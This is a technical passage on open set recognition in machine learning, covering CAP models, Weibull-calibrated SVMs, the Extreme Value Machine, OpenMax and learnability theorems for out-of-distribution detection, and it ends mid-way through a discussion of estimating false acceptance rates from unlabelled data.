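Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, proposed a general recipe for boundedness, the compact abating probability (CAP) model. In a CAP model, the probability of class membership falls off, or abates, as a point moves from the known data into open space. To make this exact, let $D(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example of the class. A class score $M$ abates if there is a function $A$, decreasing towards zero, such that

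$$M(x)\le A(D(x))\quad\text{for every }x.$$

The score itself may go up and down, as long as it stays under this falling ceiling.

A threshold on $M$ then bounds the accepted region. Suppose the classifier accepts $x$ when $M(x)\ge\delta$, for some $\delta>0$. Every accepted point then has $A(D(x))\ge\delta$. Because $A$ decreases towards zero, this can hold only up to some distance $r_\delta$. Every accepted point therefore lies within $r_\delta$ of one of the $N$ training examples, so the accepted region fits inside $N$ balls of radius $r_\delta$.

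With $A(D)=e^{-D}$ and a threshold of 0.1, a point can pass only if it lies within $\ln 10\approx2.3$ of a training example. In the plane, a ball of that radius has an area of about 16.7, so 50 training examples give an accepted area of at most about 833 square units. Any overlap between the balls makes the area smaller. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 doubles the radius and raises the limit to about 3,331, and a threshold of zero removes the limit.

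Multiplying a CAP score by any score between 0 and 1 gives a product that also abates, because multiplying by a number no greater than 1 cannot increase the CAP score. A designer can therefore bound the open space risk of almost any classifier by multiplying its output by a CAP score.

The Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM), from the same 2014 paper, uses this idea. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), where the group works, describes it as a combination of a probability of inclusion, a probability of exclusion and a one-class model. The W-SVM rejects any input that has too little support from the positive data under the one-class model, whatever the other two probabilities are. For the remaining inputs, the inclusion probability measures how well the binary SVM's score fits the positive class, and the exclusion probability measures how poorly it fits the known negatives. Scheirer,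 Jain and Boult report significantly better results than the best existing methods on object detection and character recognition. UCCS says the W-SVM is generally more accurate than the group's simpler alternative but requires more computation. Its page also lists an erratum to the 2014 paper, which is relevant to anyone relying on the exact theorems.

### When an RBF support vector machine is bounded

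An RBF SVM has the score

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b,$$

where the $x_i$ are training examples that became support vectors, the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive, $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The classifier accepts $x$ if $f(x)>0$. Every exponential vanishes far from the data, so the score tends to $b$ in all directions. If $b$ is positive, the classifier accepts everything beyond some distance. If $b$ is negative, it rejects everything beyond some distance, and its open space risk is finite.

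For a negative bias the distance is easy to limit. Let $S$ be the sum of the weights of the positive support vectors, and let $D$ be the distance to the nearest of them. Dropping the negative terms gives $f(x)\le Se^{-\gamma D^2}+b$, so an accepted point must satisfy

$$D<\sqrt{\frac{\ln(S/|b|)}{\gamma}}.$$

With $S=5$, $\gamma=1$ and $b=-0.5$, the limit is 1.5. With $b=-0.05$, it is 2.1. With $b=+0.01$, there is no limit, even though decisions near the training data may hardly have changed. At exactly $b=0$, the outcome depends on whether the outermost support vectors in each direction are positive or negative.

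Ordinary training does not control the sign of $b$. With two classes, swapping their roles turns $f$ into $-f$ and $b$ into $-b$, so unless $b$ is zero, the classifier assigns all of distant space to one of them. With more classes and a separate machine for each, all the biases can be negative, but a designer has to check them, force them to be negative during training, or set each machine's acceptance threshold above its $b$.

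Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, illustrate the fault with two known classes in the plane. A binary RBF SVM separates them well, but the region for the first class extends too far to one side and includes all the unknown points there. A one-class SVM rejects those points but also covers most of the second known class, because it is trained without negative examples. The usual remedy is to fit an S-shaped curve that turns SVM scores into probabilities, and then set a threshold on the probability. Jain and colleagues object that this fit treats every score as coming from a known positive or a known negative class.

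Their own classifier, the $P_I$-SVM, keeps the binary SVM but fits the probability to positive examples only. For each class, it collects the positive training scores above zero and keeps the lowest of them, one and a half times as many as the class has positive support vectors. These scores lie nearest the decision boundary. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the smallest and largest values of samples, recommends a Weibull distribution for low extremes that have a lower bound. The probability of inclusion for a score $s$ is then

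$$1-\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right],$$

with location $\tau$, scale $\lambda$ and shape $\kappa$ estimated from the retained scores. It is zero for $s$ below $\tau$. The classifier multiplies it by the prior probability of the class and rejects the input if no class reaches a threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was the prior probability of an unknown input, which a user has to supply from knowledge of the application.

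Jain and colleagues used the six-digit test, which trains on the digits 0 to 5 and tests on all ten. An SVM with a separate machine for each class is about 98% accurate on MNIST when trained on all the digits. In the six-digit test it loses much of that accuracy, even with a probability threshold, and the $P_I$-SVM loses less. The gain comes from a better-placed boundary and does not by itself establish a bound. The probability of inclusion increases with the SVM score, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to one on the score. The accepted region is bounded if the score threshold is above $b$ and infinite if it is below.

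### The Extreme Value Machine and OpenMax

The Extreme Value Machine, by Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), does without an SVM and builds the falling ceiling around individual training examples. For each example, it measures half the distance to the nearest examples of other classes and fits a Weibull distribution to these margins. This gives the example a probability of inclusion,

$$\Psi_i(x)=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right],$$

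which is 1 at the example and falls towards 0 with distance. The class score is the largest $\Psi_i$ among the examples of the class. To save memory, the machine keeps only a subset of examples, the extreme vectors, whose regions cover the rest. New classes can join later without retraining from scratch.

With a threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the accepted region is a union of balls, and the ball around example $i$ has radius $\lambda_i(\ln(1/\delta))^{1/\kappa_i}$. For $\kappa_i=2$ and $\delta=0.5$, this is $0.83\lambda_i$. Boult and colleagues therefore count the machine among the designs with bounded risk. But the size of the balls depends on which other classes were present in training. If the training set includes 9s, the balls around many 4s are small because 9s lie close to them. Without 9s, the machine measures its margins to a more distant digit, and the balls grow, partly into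 the space that 9s will occupy. The bound holds in both cases, but it is looser in directions where a similar class is missing.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016) as a replacement for the softmax, applies the same statistics to neural networks. For each known class, it averages the raw score vectors of the correctly classified training examples and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances from that average. For a new input, the fitted distribution gives each leading class a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input's distance from the class average. OpenMax moves that fraction of the class's raw score to an extra class, "unknown", and then applies a softmax to all the scores, including the new one.

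Suppose an image of a 9 gets raw scores of 10 for the digit 4, 2 for the digit 5 and 0 for the other four digits. Suppose also that OpenMax revises only the leading score, and that the distance from the average 4 is large enough to move a fraction of 0.7 of that score to "unknown". The 4 then has a score of 3 and "unknown" has 7, and the softmax gives "unknown" 97%. If the fraction is 0.3, the scores are reversed and the 4 gets 97%. As the distance grows, the fraction approaches 1 and, if the leading score is positive, nearly all of it moves to "unknown". So OpenMax, unlike the plain softmax, becomes less likely to accept an input as its scores grow beyond anything seen in training. However, OpenMax measures distance between vectors of raw scores, not between images.

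### A finite region can hold every image

A bound guarantees that the accepted region ends somewhere but doesn't determine where. In the pixel space of MNIST, each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so no two images can be farther apart than $\sqrt{784}=28$. A classifier that accepts when $e^{-D/13}\ge0.1$ has a radius of $13\ln10\approx29.9$. It is a CAP model with finite open space risk, but it accepts every possible image, so its FAR is 100% whatever the unknown inputs are.

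For deep features, a bound on open space risk can guarantee even less. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) proves that bounded risk can always be achieved for such features. If the inputs come from a bounded range and the network combines finitely many bounded functions, each feature stays between some limits $L$ and $U$, so every feature vector lies in the box $[L,U]^d$. The proof takes any classifier on these features and adds a rule that rejects every feature vector outside the box.

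The extra rule makes the accepted region bounded, but no input can trigger it, because no input produces a feature vector outside the box. A network trained on six digits, with no other reject option, would still label every letter and smudge as a digit, and its open space risk would be formally finite. The same argument applies to ReLU networks on ordinary images. ReLU units have no upper limit of their own, but pixel values lie in a closed box, and a continuous function on a closed box has a maximum, so the features are still bounded. According to the review, bounded risk matters for classifiers in unbounded spaces and not for deep features.

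A bound in feature space does not always give a bound in input space. For example, projecting the plane onto its horizontal axis turns the infinite slab into a short interval. A deep network discards far more information than this projection does, since it learns to discard differences within a class. Two very different images can therefore have almost the same features.

This matters in practice even when inputs are bounded. Dhamija and colleagues' network placed some Devanagari characters among the digits in feature space, and no boundary in that space can separate them. All the designs above limit acceptance by distance or score in some space, which helps only against unknown inputs that lie apart from the known classes in that space.

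### A loss function without a bound

Dhamija and colleagues took a different approach and changed the training of the network. Their entropic open-set loss treats known and negative examples differently. With $C$ known classes and softmax outputs $p_1,\dots,p_C$, it is

$$J(x)=\begin{cases}-\ln p_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{C}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{C}\ln p_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to a negative class.}\end{cases}$$

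The first line is the usual loss for classification. The second is lowest when all the outputs are equal. For six digits, a training letter with an output of 1/6 for each digit has a loss of $\ln6\approx1.79$. If the network instead gives 95% to one digit and 1% to each of the others, the loss is 3.85. Training therefore pushes the network's confidence on letters towards about 17%, where a threshold can reject them. A variant, the objectosphere loss, also pushes the features of negative examples towards the origin and those of known examples away from it.

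Neither version satisfies the 2019 criterion. The loss constrains the network only at the training examples, and the network is still a ReLU network, so by Hein and colleagues' theorem it accepts an infinite region for any threshold below 1. Boult and colleagues concede that the risk is formally unbounded but report that the loss outperformed OpenMax in tests.

Boult co-authored both methods, so the concession does not come from a rival. The comparison is uneven because the entropic loss is trained on negative examples and OpenMax is not. Part of the entropic loss's advantage may come from negatives that resemble the unknown inputs in the test, and OpenMax could do better on other unknown inputs. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a bound on open space risk as a sign of lower error. The 1-vs-set machine had already outperformed ordinary SVMs, although the region it accepts is infinite.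 Both it and the entropic loss reject more of the unknown inputs that occur in tests, and those inputs are not infinitely far from the training data.

### Bounding the false acceptance rate itself

A proof that limits the FAR instead of the volume needs an assumption about the unknown inputs. *Beyond the Simplex* (Sharma and Mourya, 2026) supplies one for classifiers that compare features with fixed points called prototypes, one for each known class. The prototypes are classically the corners of a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and has all its corners equally far apart. For $C$ classes this needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, so six digits need five dimensions. The paper's results also cover fewer dimensions, provided that the prototypes have the same length $R$ and add up to zero.

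The score of a feature vector $z$ is a ratio,

$$U(z)=\frac{\text{distance from } z \text{ to the nearest prototype}}{\text{average distance from } z \text{ to the other prototypes}},$$

and the classifier accepts $z$ if $U(z)\le\theta$. The score is 0 at a prototype and tends to 1 far from all of them, because the distances become nearly equal. For any $\theta<1$ the accepted region is therefore bounded. If $A_j$ is the average distance from prototype $j$ to the others, accepted points near it lie within $\theta A_j/(1-\theta)$ of it. At $\theta=0.5$ this guaranteed limit equals $A_j$, so in a simplex it reaches as far as the neighbouring prototypes. Up to here the result is a bound of the familiar kind.

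To bound the FAR, Sharma and Mourya first rescale every feature vector to length $R$, so that the vectors differ only in direction. They then assume that the directions of the unknown inputs are nearly uniform. This means that, for every direction $v$ and every number $t$ between 0 and 1, the probability that an unknown input's direction has an inner product of at least $t$ with $v$ differs from its value under a uniform distribution by at most the same $\delta_{\text{cap}}$.

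On the sphere, the accepted directions lie inside $C$ round caps, one around each prototype. Write

$$t_\theta=\frac{1-\theta^2}{1+\theta^2/(C-1)}.$$

A direction can be accepted only if its inner product with some prototype's direction is at least $t_\theta$. Under a uniform distribution, the chance of landing in one such cap is at most $e^{-(d-1)t_\theta^2/2}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Adding up the $C$ caps and the allowed deviations gives

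$$\mathrm{FAR}(\theta)\le C\,e^{-(d-1)t_\theta^2/2}+C\,\delta_{\text{cap}}.$$

For six digits and $\theta=0.5$, $t_\theta$ is 0.71. If the directions are exactly uniform, 27 features are enough to guarantee a FAR below 1%. Sharma and Mourya also derive a bound without the rescaling, assuming that unknown feature vectors of any given length are equally likely to point in any direction.

They checked the first bound by drawing 5,000 artificial unknown inputs uniformly from a sphere, with four known classes and $\theta=0.2$:

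| Number of features | Measured FAR | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 66% |
| 8 | none accepted | 17% |
| 16 | none accepted | 0.5% |
| 32 | none accepted | 0.0004% |

The bound holds, though it is very loose in low dimensions. The artificial inputs satisfy the assumption by construction, so the experiment cannot show whether real unknown inputs satisfy it.

There is good reason to doubt that the directions of unknown inputs are uniform. This assumption again relies on the principle of indifference, now for directions in a learned feature space. A network that has learned to move 4s towards one prototype will probably move many 9s the same way. If every unknown input is a 9 and lands beside the prototype for 4, $\delta_{\text{cap}}$ is close to 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. Milder clustering can also make the bound loose. If a tenth of the unknown inputs cluster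 around one prototype and the rest are spread evenly, $\delta_{\text{cap}}$ is about 0.1. With six classes, the bound is then about 60% or more, although the actual FAR may be near 10%. Sharma and Mourya note that this kind of alignment can make the bound loose, and recommend using the bound to compare trends across dimensions, not to predict a FAR.

Their tests on real images measured how well the score separates known from unknown inputs, and did not check the bound. They trained networks with eight features and compared the ratio score with other scores on the same features, using AUROC, the probability that a random known input is scored as more known than a random unknown one. With four known classes from the CIFAR-10 image collection and ten unknown ones from CIFAR-100, the ratio score reached 63.9% and a score based on 50 nearest neighbours reached 82.6%. With 80 known and 20 unknown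 CIFAR-100 classes, the ratio score reached 51.8%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and the nearest-neighbour score reached 70.4%. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the ratio score roughly matched the best alternative, at about 82%. The proof does not cover the other scores, so on the CIFAR images a designer has to choose between the score with the guarantee and one that separates known from unknown inputs better.

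To use the bound with a known $\delta_{\text{cap}}$, a designer would have to estimate $\delta_{\text{cap}}$ from the features of unknown inputs. Sharma and Mourya's procedure compares such features with a uniform distribution along randomly chosen directions. It can miss the worst direction, so it gives no guaranteed upper limit on $\delta_{\text{cap}}$. For 1,500 artificial inputs that were uniform in 16 dimensions, it returned 0.044 through sampling error alone, which would add 26 percentage points to the bound for six classes. A designer who had 1,500 representative unknown inputs could instead estimate the FAR directly, by running the classifier on them and counting the acceptances, with a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points.

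## Why labelled data cannot reveal the error on unknown inputs

Sharma and Mourya's bound on the FAR contains a quantity that a designer can estimate only from unknown inputs. Other attempts to estimate or bound the FAR from labelled data have the same problem, because the total error combines the error on known inputs with the error on unknown inputs, and labelled data provide information only about the first.

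### The two parts of the error

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the inputs in use come from unknown classes. The total error of a classifier $f$ is then

$$R^{\alpha}(f)=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(f)+\alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(f).$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ is the expected loss on known classes, including misclassifications and false rejections, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the expected loss on unknown classes. If every wrong response has a loss of 1, $R_{\text{out}}$ is the FAR. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this decomposition and notes that $R_{\text{out}}$ cannot be analysed directly from samples of known classes. The paper's error bound assumes a distribution for the unknown inputs.

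If a digit classifier makes errors on 2% of known digits and a tenth of its inputs are unknown, its total error is 1.8% plus a tenth of its FAR, which puts it between 1.8% and 11.8%. If half the inputs are unknown, the range is 1% to 51%. The designer can measure the 2% from labelled digits, but not the FAR or the share of unknown inputs, $\alpha$. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, count the missing $\alpha$ among the core difficulties of the problem.

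Labelled examples of a negative class, such as letters, show only how often the classifier accepts that class, not its error on unknown inputs.

### Two worlds with the same training data

The same digit classifier could be used in two worlds where the known digits have the same distribution but the unknown inputs differ. In world A, the classifier rejects every unknown input, such as a smudge with low scores for all six digits, so its FAR is 0. In world B, it accepts every unknown input, such as a 9 that it reads as a 4, so its FAR is 1.

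Now let $\hat g$ be any estimate of the FAR computed from the training data. Since a training set gives no clue to which world it came from, $\hat g$ is the same number in both. Its errors in the two worlds satisfy

$$|\hat g-0|+|\hat g-1|\ge 1,$$

so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. An estimate of 5% is off by 5 percentage points in world A and by 95 in world B. The safest answer is 50%, which is wrong by half in both. If the estimation method involves chance, averaging the inequality over its outcomes gives the same limit for the expected error. For the total error, the limit is $\alpha/2$.

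The proof requires only that unknown inputs could fall both where the classifier accepts and where it rejects, so it does not apply to a classifier that accepts everything, whose FAR is always 1. Outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible FARs. If a designer knows that at least 80% of the unknown inputs will be blank scans, which the classifier rejects, the FAR is at most 20%, and an estimate of 10% is off by no more than 10 percentage points. In general, if the FAR could be anything from $a$ to $b$, the best estimate is guaranteed only to be within $(b-a)/2$ of it.

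Benchmark results can come close to these two extreme worlds. *GradPCA* (2025) reports tests of many scores on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages relative to the features' usual spread. On one network, the threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 30% of a set of texture images and 99% of a set of nature photographs. A single estimate of the share accepted, computed from the ImageNet training data, would have been off by at least 34 percentage points for one of the two sets.

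### More data, cross-validation and calibration

More labelled data make the estimate of $R_{\text{in}}$ more precise. An error rate of 2% measured on 10,000 fresh digits has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, and on a million digits it would be 0.014. But worlds A and B have the same distribution of known digits, so we could not distinguish them even if we knew that distribution exactly.

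Cross-validation repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. With a random split, both parts contain the same six digits, so the result is another estimate of $R_{\text{in}}$. Removing every 5 from training makes it possible to measure a false acceptance rate, but only for 5s and for a classifier trained on only five digits. The rate for 9s may differ.

Calibration adjusts a classifier's confidence to match how often it is right. Suppose it gives 900 known digits a confidence of 95% and labels 855 of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. In world B, it might give the same confidence to 100 unknown inputs and be wrong about all of them. Its accuracy at that confidence would then be 85.5%, compared with 95% in world A. Similarly, a threshold chosen to accept 95% of known digits fixes the false rejection rate at 5% but does not determine the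 FAR.

### Learning when known and unknown inputs may overlap

The two-worlds proof concerns the error of a given classifier, whereas most of the theoretical literature is about whether a training algorithm can find a good classifier from known data alone. That literature uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, in which an algorithm must, with high probability, find a classifier whose error is close to the lowest that any classifier in a chosen set can achieve.

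Fang and colleagues call a pair of known and unknown distributions, together with its $\alpha$, a domain. Detection is learnable if an algorithm's expected gap to the best classifier shrinks to zero as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed domain. Ordinary supervised learning can succeed with no restriction on the distribution, but if every domain is allowed, no detection algorithm succeeds when the set of classifiers contains more than one rule for accepting and rejecting. They first proved such results in a 2022 conference paper, and the 2024 version extends them to AUROC.

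Overlap between the known and unknown distributions is enough to cause failure. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 on a line, unknown inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 3, and a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs are unknown. A sensible classifier accepts everything below 1 and rejects everything above 2, so it only has to decide what to do between 1 and 2. Accepting there adds $\alpha/2$ to the total error, and rejecting adds $(1-\alpha)/2$. These errors are 0.05 and 0.45 when $\alpha=0.1$, and the reverse when $\alpha=0.9$. The training data are the same in both cases. An algorithm that decides by tossing a fair coin has an expected error of 0.25 in each case, which is 0.20 above the best possible, and no amount of training data reduces this gap.

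Fang and colleagues express the problem as a condition on the lowest achievable errors:

$$\inf_f R^{\alpha}(f)=(1-\alpha)\inf_f R_{\text{in}}(f)+\alpha\inf_f R_{\text{out}}(f).$$

In the example, accepting everything makes $R_{\text{in}}$ zero and rejecting everything makes $R_{\text{out}}$ zero, so the right side is zero. No single classifier makes both zero, so the left side is positive. The equation therefore fails, and detection is not learnable. If there are only finitely many possible training distributions and the feature space is bounded, detection is provably learnable exactly when, for each training distribution, one classifier is nearly optimal on both known and unknown inputs in every world that shares that distribution.

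The example depends on $\alpha$ being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that if $\alpha$ is given in advance, some problems with overlap become learnable. Even then, the best achievable error may be large, such as 25% in the example at $\alpha=0.5$.

*SCOD* (2024) extends the impossibility result to selective classification, where the classifier may also decline to label known inputs. The paper considers it "futile" to try to develop an efficient learning algorithm from known data alone without assumptions about the distribution.

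### Disjoint supports are not enough

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its inputs can occur. If the supports for known and unknown inputs do not overlap, a perfect detector exists, but an algorithm may still be unable to find it.

Fang and colleagues prove one such result using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can accept and reject in every possible combination. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for learnability. When unknown inputs must also be rejected, a finite VC dimension makes learning impossible if every input is rejected by some classifier in the set and the number of points a classifier can accept is unlimited. Typical neural networks of fixed size have a finite VC dimension.

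When known and unknown inputs have disjoint supports, sufficiently large fully connected networks can learn to detect unknown inputs if and only if the feature space is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so about $10^{1888}$ images are possible. But the guarantee must cover cases where an unknown image could be any image missing from the training set. In the worst case, the algorithm would need about as many training examples as there are possible images.

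Garov and Chaudhuri remove the restriction on the set of classifiers and consider only the decision to accept or reject. Disjoint supports are still insufficient, because they prove that for every algorithm there is a domain with disjoint supports where its expected total error is at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$.

Their proof starts with known inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Now cut a tiny gap around some point $y$ out of the known distribution, and let every unknown input fall exactly on $y$. If the gap is small enough, a training set of any given size will almost certainly look as it would have without the gap. Suppose an algorithm keeps its expected total error at or below $\lambda$ in all these cases. Unknown inputs contribute $\alpha$ times the chance that it accepts $y$, so that chance can be at most about $\lambda/\alpha$. The same is true for every $y$. On average,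 the algorithm therefore accepts at most a share $\lambda/\alpha$ of the interval, and when there is no gap it rejects the rest of the known inputs. Hence

$$\lambda\ge(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\right),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \lambda\ge\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

If a tenth of the inputs are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee an expected total error below 9%. Accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

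The construction also disproves a conjecture from Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper. They proposed that detection is learnable if the set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension and, for each domain, contains a classifier that is nearly optimal on both known and unknown inputs. The classifiers that accept the whole interval except one point meet both requirements, with a VC dimension of 1.

### Conditions that make learning possible

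Learning becomes possible under stronger assumptions, in one of two senses. Detection is uniformly learnable if the designer can name, before collecting any data, a number of training examples that is enough for every allowed domain. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always stops eventually and reaches the required accuracy with the required probability, but the number of examples depends on the domain and has no limit known in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain these results:

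| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a given distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the known support has a bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports and a smooth density for known or unknown inputs | Yes | Yes, if the known support has a bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports and a convex known support, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
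| The same, with a density for known inputs | Yes | No, even with a bounded diameter |

"No" means that the assumption is not enough in general. Particular cases may still be learnable.

If a minimum distance $\tau$ separates unknown inputs from known ones, the algorithm accepts every point within $\tau$ of a training example. No unknown input can lie that close, so the FAR is zero even with one training example. More examples only reduce false rejections. The accepted region is a union of balls, much like that of the Extreme Value Machine, but the radius here comes from an assumption about the unknown inputs.

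The number of examples can be very large. The proof divides the space into small cubes and requires enough training examples that nearly all the known data lie in cubes containing at least one. For data in a disc of radius 1, with $\tau=0.2$, an error of at most 5% and a confidence of 95%, about 155,000 examples suffice. In ten dimensions the same formula gives about $10^{21}$. Data concentrated in a small part of the space would need fewer.

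A smoothness assumption can replace the minimum distance. A density $p$ is Hölder continuous if $|p(x)-p(y)|\le C\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}$ for fixed constants $C$ and $\gamma$. If the density of unknown inputs is Hölder continuous and the supports are disjoint, that density is zero at every known point and can rise only gradually nearby. For $C=\gamma=1$ in the plane, a ball of radius 0.1 around a known point holds at most about 0.2% of the unknown inputs. Halving the radius takes about four times as many balls to cover the same data, but each holds at most an eighth as many unknown inputs, so the upper bound on the FAR is halved. If the density of known inputs is smooth instead, the algorithm estimates it and accepts only the regions where it is high enough. In both cases, the designer must supply $C$ and $\gamma$ in advance.

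If the known support is convex, the algorithm can accept the smallest convex region that contains the training examples, and no unknown input can lie inside it. But if most known inputs lie exactly on a circle, this region can be a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it misses nearly all new known inputs. Requiring the known inputs to have a probability density rules out this case, but most of them can still lie in an arbitrarily thin ring, so no fixed number of training examples is always enough to avoid rejecting most new known inputs.

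*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for other shapes. The learner is given the family of shapes to which the positive region belongs, but it receives only positive examples. The paper recalls a remark by Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning in 1984, that it may be reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but one may prefer not to do so for non-elephants.

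If the region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the learner can return the smallest such rectangle that contains its positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true region and approaches it as examples accumulate. Half-planes can't be learned from positive examples alone, although they are among the easiest shapes to learn when negative examples are also available. A family of shapes can be learned from positive examples alone exactly when the family of all their finite intersections has finite VC dimension. Rectangles meet this condition because their intersections are also rectangles. Half-planes don't, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which have infinite VC dimension. This criterion applies when the learner may return any region. Ben-David and colleagues show that a stricter condition is necessary when the learner must return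 a shape from the original family.

### A learnable problem with an unknown error

Proving that a problem is learnable does not let a designer estimate the error of an existing classifier. Suppose the known data fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and unknown inputs are guaranteed to lie more than 0.5 from the disc. By Garov and Chaudhuri's theorem, this problem is uniformly learnable. But a linear classifier that accepts the half-plane $x>0$ has a FAR of 1 if all the unknown inputs are near $(5,0)$ and 0 if they are all near $(-5,0)$. Both cases satisfy the guarantee, and the two-worlds proof applies unchanged.

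The theorem gives an error guarantee for the classifier that its own algorithm builds. A designer can extend that guarantee to an existing classifier by adding a rule that rejects any input farther than 0.5 from every training example. Under the assumption, the combined classifier has a FAR of zero, though it may reject many known inputs if the training examples are sparse.

An impossibility theorem means that every algorithm does poorly on at least one allowed domain. That domain may not be the one that occurs in use, so the theorem doesn't imply that a given classifier is bad. The linear classifier above has a perfect FAR when the unknown inputs are near $(-5,0)$, but nothing in its training data indicates this.

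### Whether real data meet the conditions

Detectors often do well on benchmarks despite these theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have "certain good properties", such as separation between known and unknown inputs, and that benchmarks may contain average cases rather than the worst cases covered by the theorems. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that detection is learnable with a suitable set of classifiers when unknown images differ from known ones in both content and style, as textures differ from digits. For similar images, such as those in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they warn that the distributions may overlap, and they leave open whether detection is feasible.

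This is a plausible explanation for success on those benchmarks, but it does not help a designer who has only labelled data from known classes, because the minimum distance depends on the unknown inputs as well as the known ones. The training images of 4s are the same whether the nearest 9 that will ever arrive is at a distance of 5 or 0.5. With $\tau=2$, the FAR is guaranteed to be zero in the first case, but the classifier may accept every 9 in the second. The distance also depends on the feature space.

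Some of the conditions concern only the known inputs, and these are slightly easier to check. The bounded diameter follows from the range of pixel values. Smoothness and convexity are harder to check, because a finite training set can always miss a gap narrow enough to fit between its examples. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof puts the unknown inputs in such a gap. Even if the known density is smooth, the theorem still requires disjoint supports, and checking that involves the unknown inputs.

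Using the average FAR over possible worlds instead of the worst case also requires an assumption, because the designer must decide how probable each world is. If worlds A and B are equally likely, the average FAR is 50%, and if A is nine times as likely as B, it is 10%. The labelled data are equally probable in both worlds, so by Bayes' rule they do not change the odds the designer chose.

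## Estimating the error with unlabelled data or assumed unknowns

Labelled data from the known classes cannot show which unknown inputs are likely to occur, so estimating the FAR requires other information. A designer can collect unlabelled inputs from use, assume a distribution for the unknown inputs, or generate artificial ones.

### The acceptance rate in use

Unlabelled inputs help because the share that a classifier accepts depends on its FAR and can be measured without labels. If a classifier accepts 95% of known digits and a tenth of its inputs are unknown, it accepts 85.5% of all inputs in world A, where it rejects every unknown, and 95.5% in world B, where it accepts every unknown.

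Let $q$ be the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts in use, and $q_K$ the share of known inputs that it accepts. Then

$$q=(1-\alpha)\,q_K+\alpha\,\mathrm{FAR},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{FAR}=q_K-\frac{q_K-q}{\alpha}.$$

The designer gets $q$ by counting and $q_K$ from labelled digits kept out of training. The share of unknown inputs, $\alpha$, has to come from somewhere else, and the answer depends heavily on it. For $q=0.88$ and $q_K=0.95$:

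| Share of unknown inputs, $\alpha$ | FAR | Unknown inputs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 13.6% |

If the designer knows nothing about $\alpha$, the FAR could be anywhere from 0 (at $\alpha=0.074$) to nearly 0.88 (when almost every input is unknown). But when $q$ is below $q_K$, the FAR rises with $\alpha$, so an upper limit on $\alpha$ gives an upper limit on the FAR.

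One way to find $\alpha$ is to hand-label a random sample of the inputs the classifier receives in use. Counting how many of the unknown inputs in that sample the classifier accepts usually gives a better estimate of the FAR than the identity does. For the middle row of the table, a sample of 500 inputs would include about 50 unknown ones, which give the FAR with a standard error of 6 percentage points. Estimating $\alpha$ from the same 500 inputs and putting it into the identity gives a standard error of 9 points, even if $q$ and $q_K$ are exact. The identity is most useful when $\alpha$ comes from elsewhere, such as long experience with similar data.

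### Shifted inputs and sampling error

The identity also assumes that the classifier accepts known inputs as often in use as in the labelled test. Suppose a dirty scanner lowers $q_K$ from 0.95 to 0.93 and the designer doesn't notice. With $q=0.88$ and $\alpha=0.10$, the formula still gives a FAR of 0.25, but the true value is 0.43. The formula multiplies any error in $q_K$ by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 9 here and 99 when $\alpha=0.01$.

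A change in the mix of known classes has the same effect. If the classifier accepts 99% of 1s but only 90% of 5s, and 5s are more common in use than in the test, $q_K$ falls even though each digit looks the same as before. Measuring $q_K$ on the training examples makes the estimated FAR too low, because classifiers tend to accept those examples more readily than new ones.

Sampling error grows in a similar way. With $n$ unlabelled inputs and $m$ labelled known ones, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

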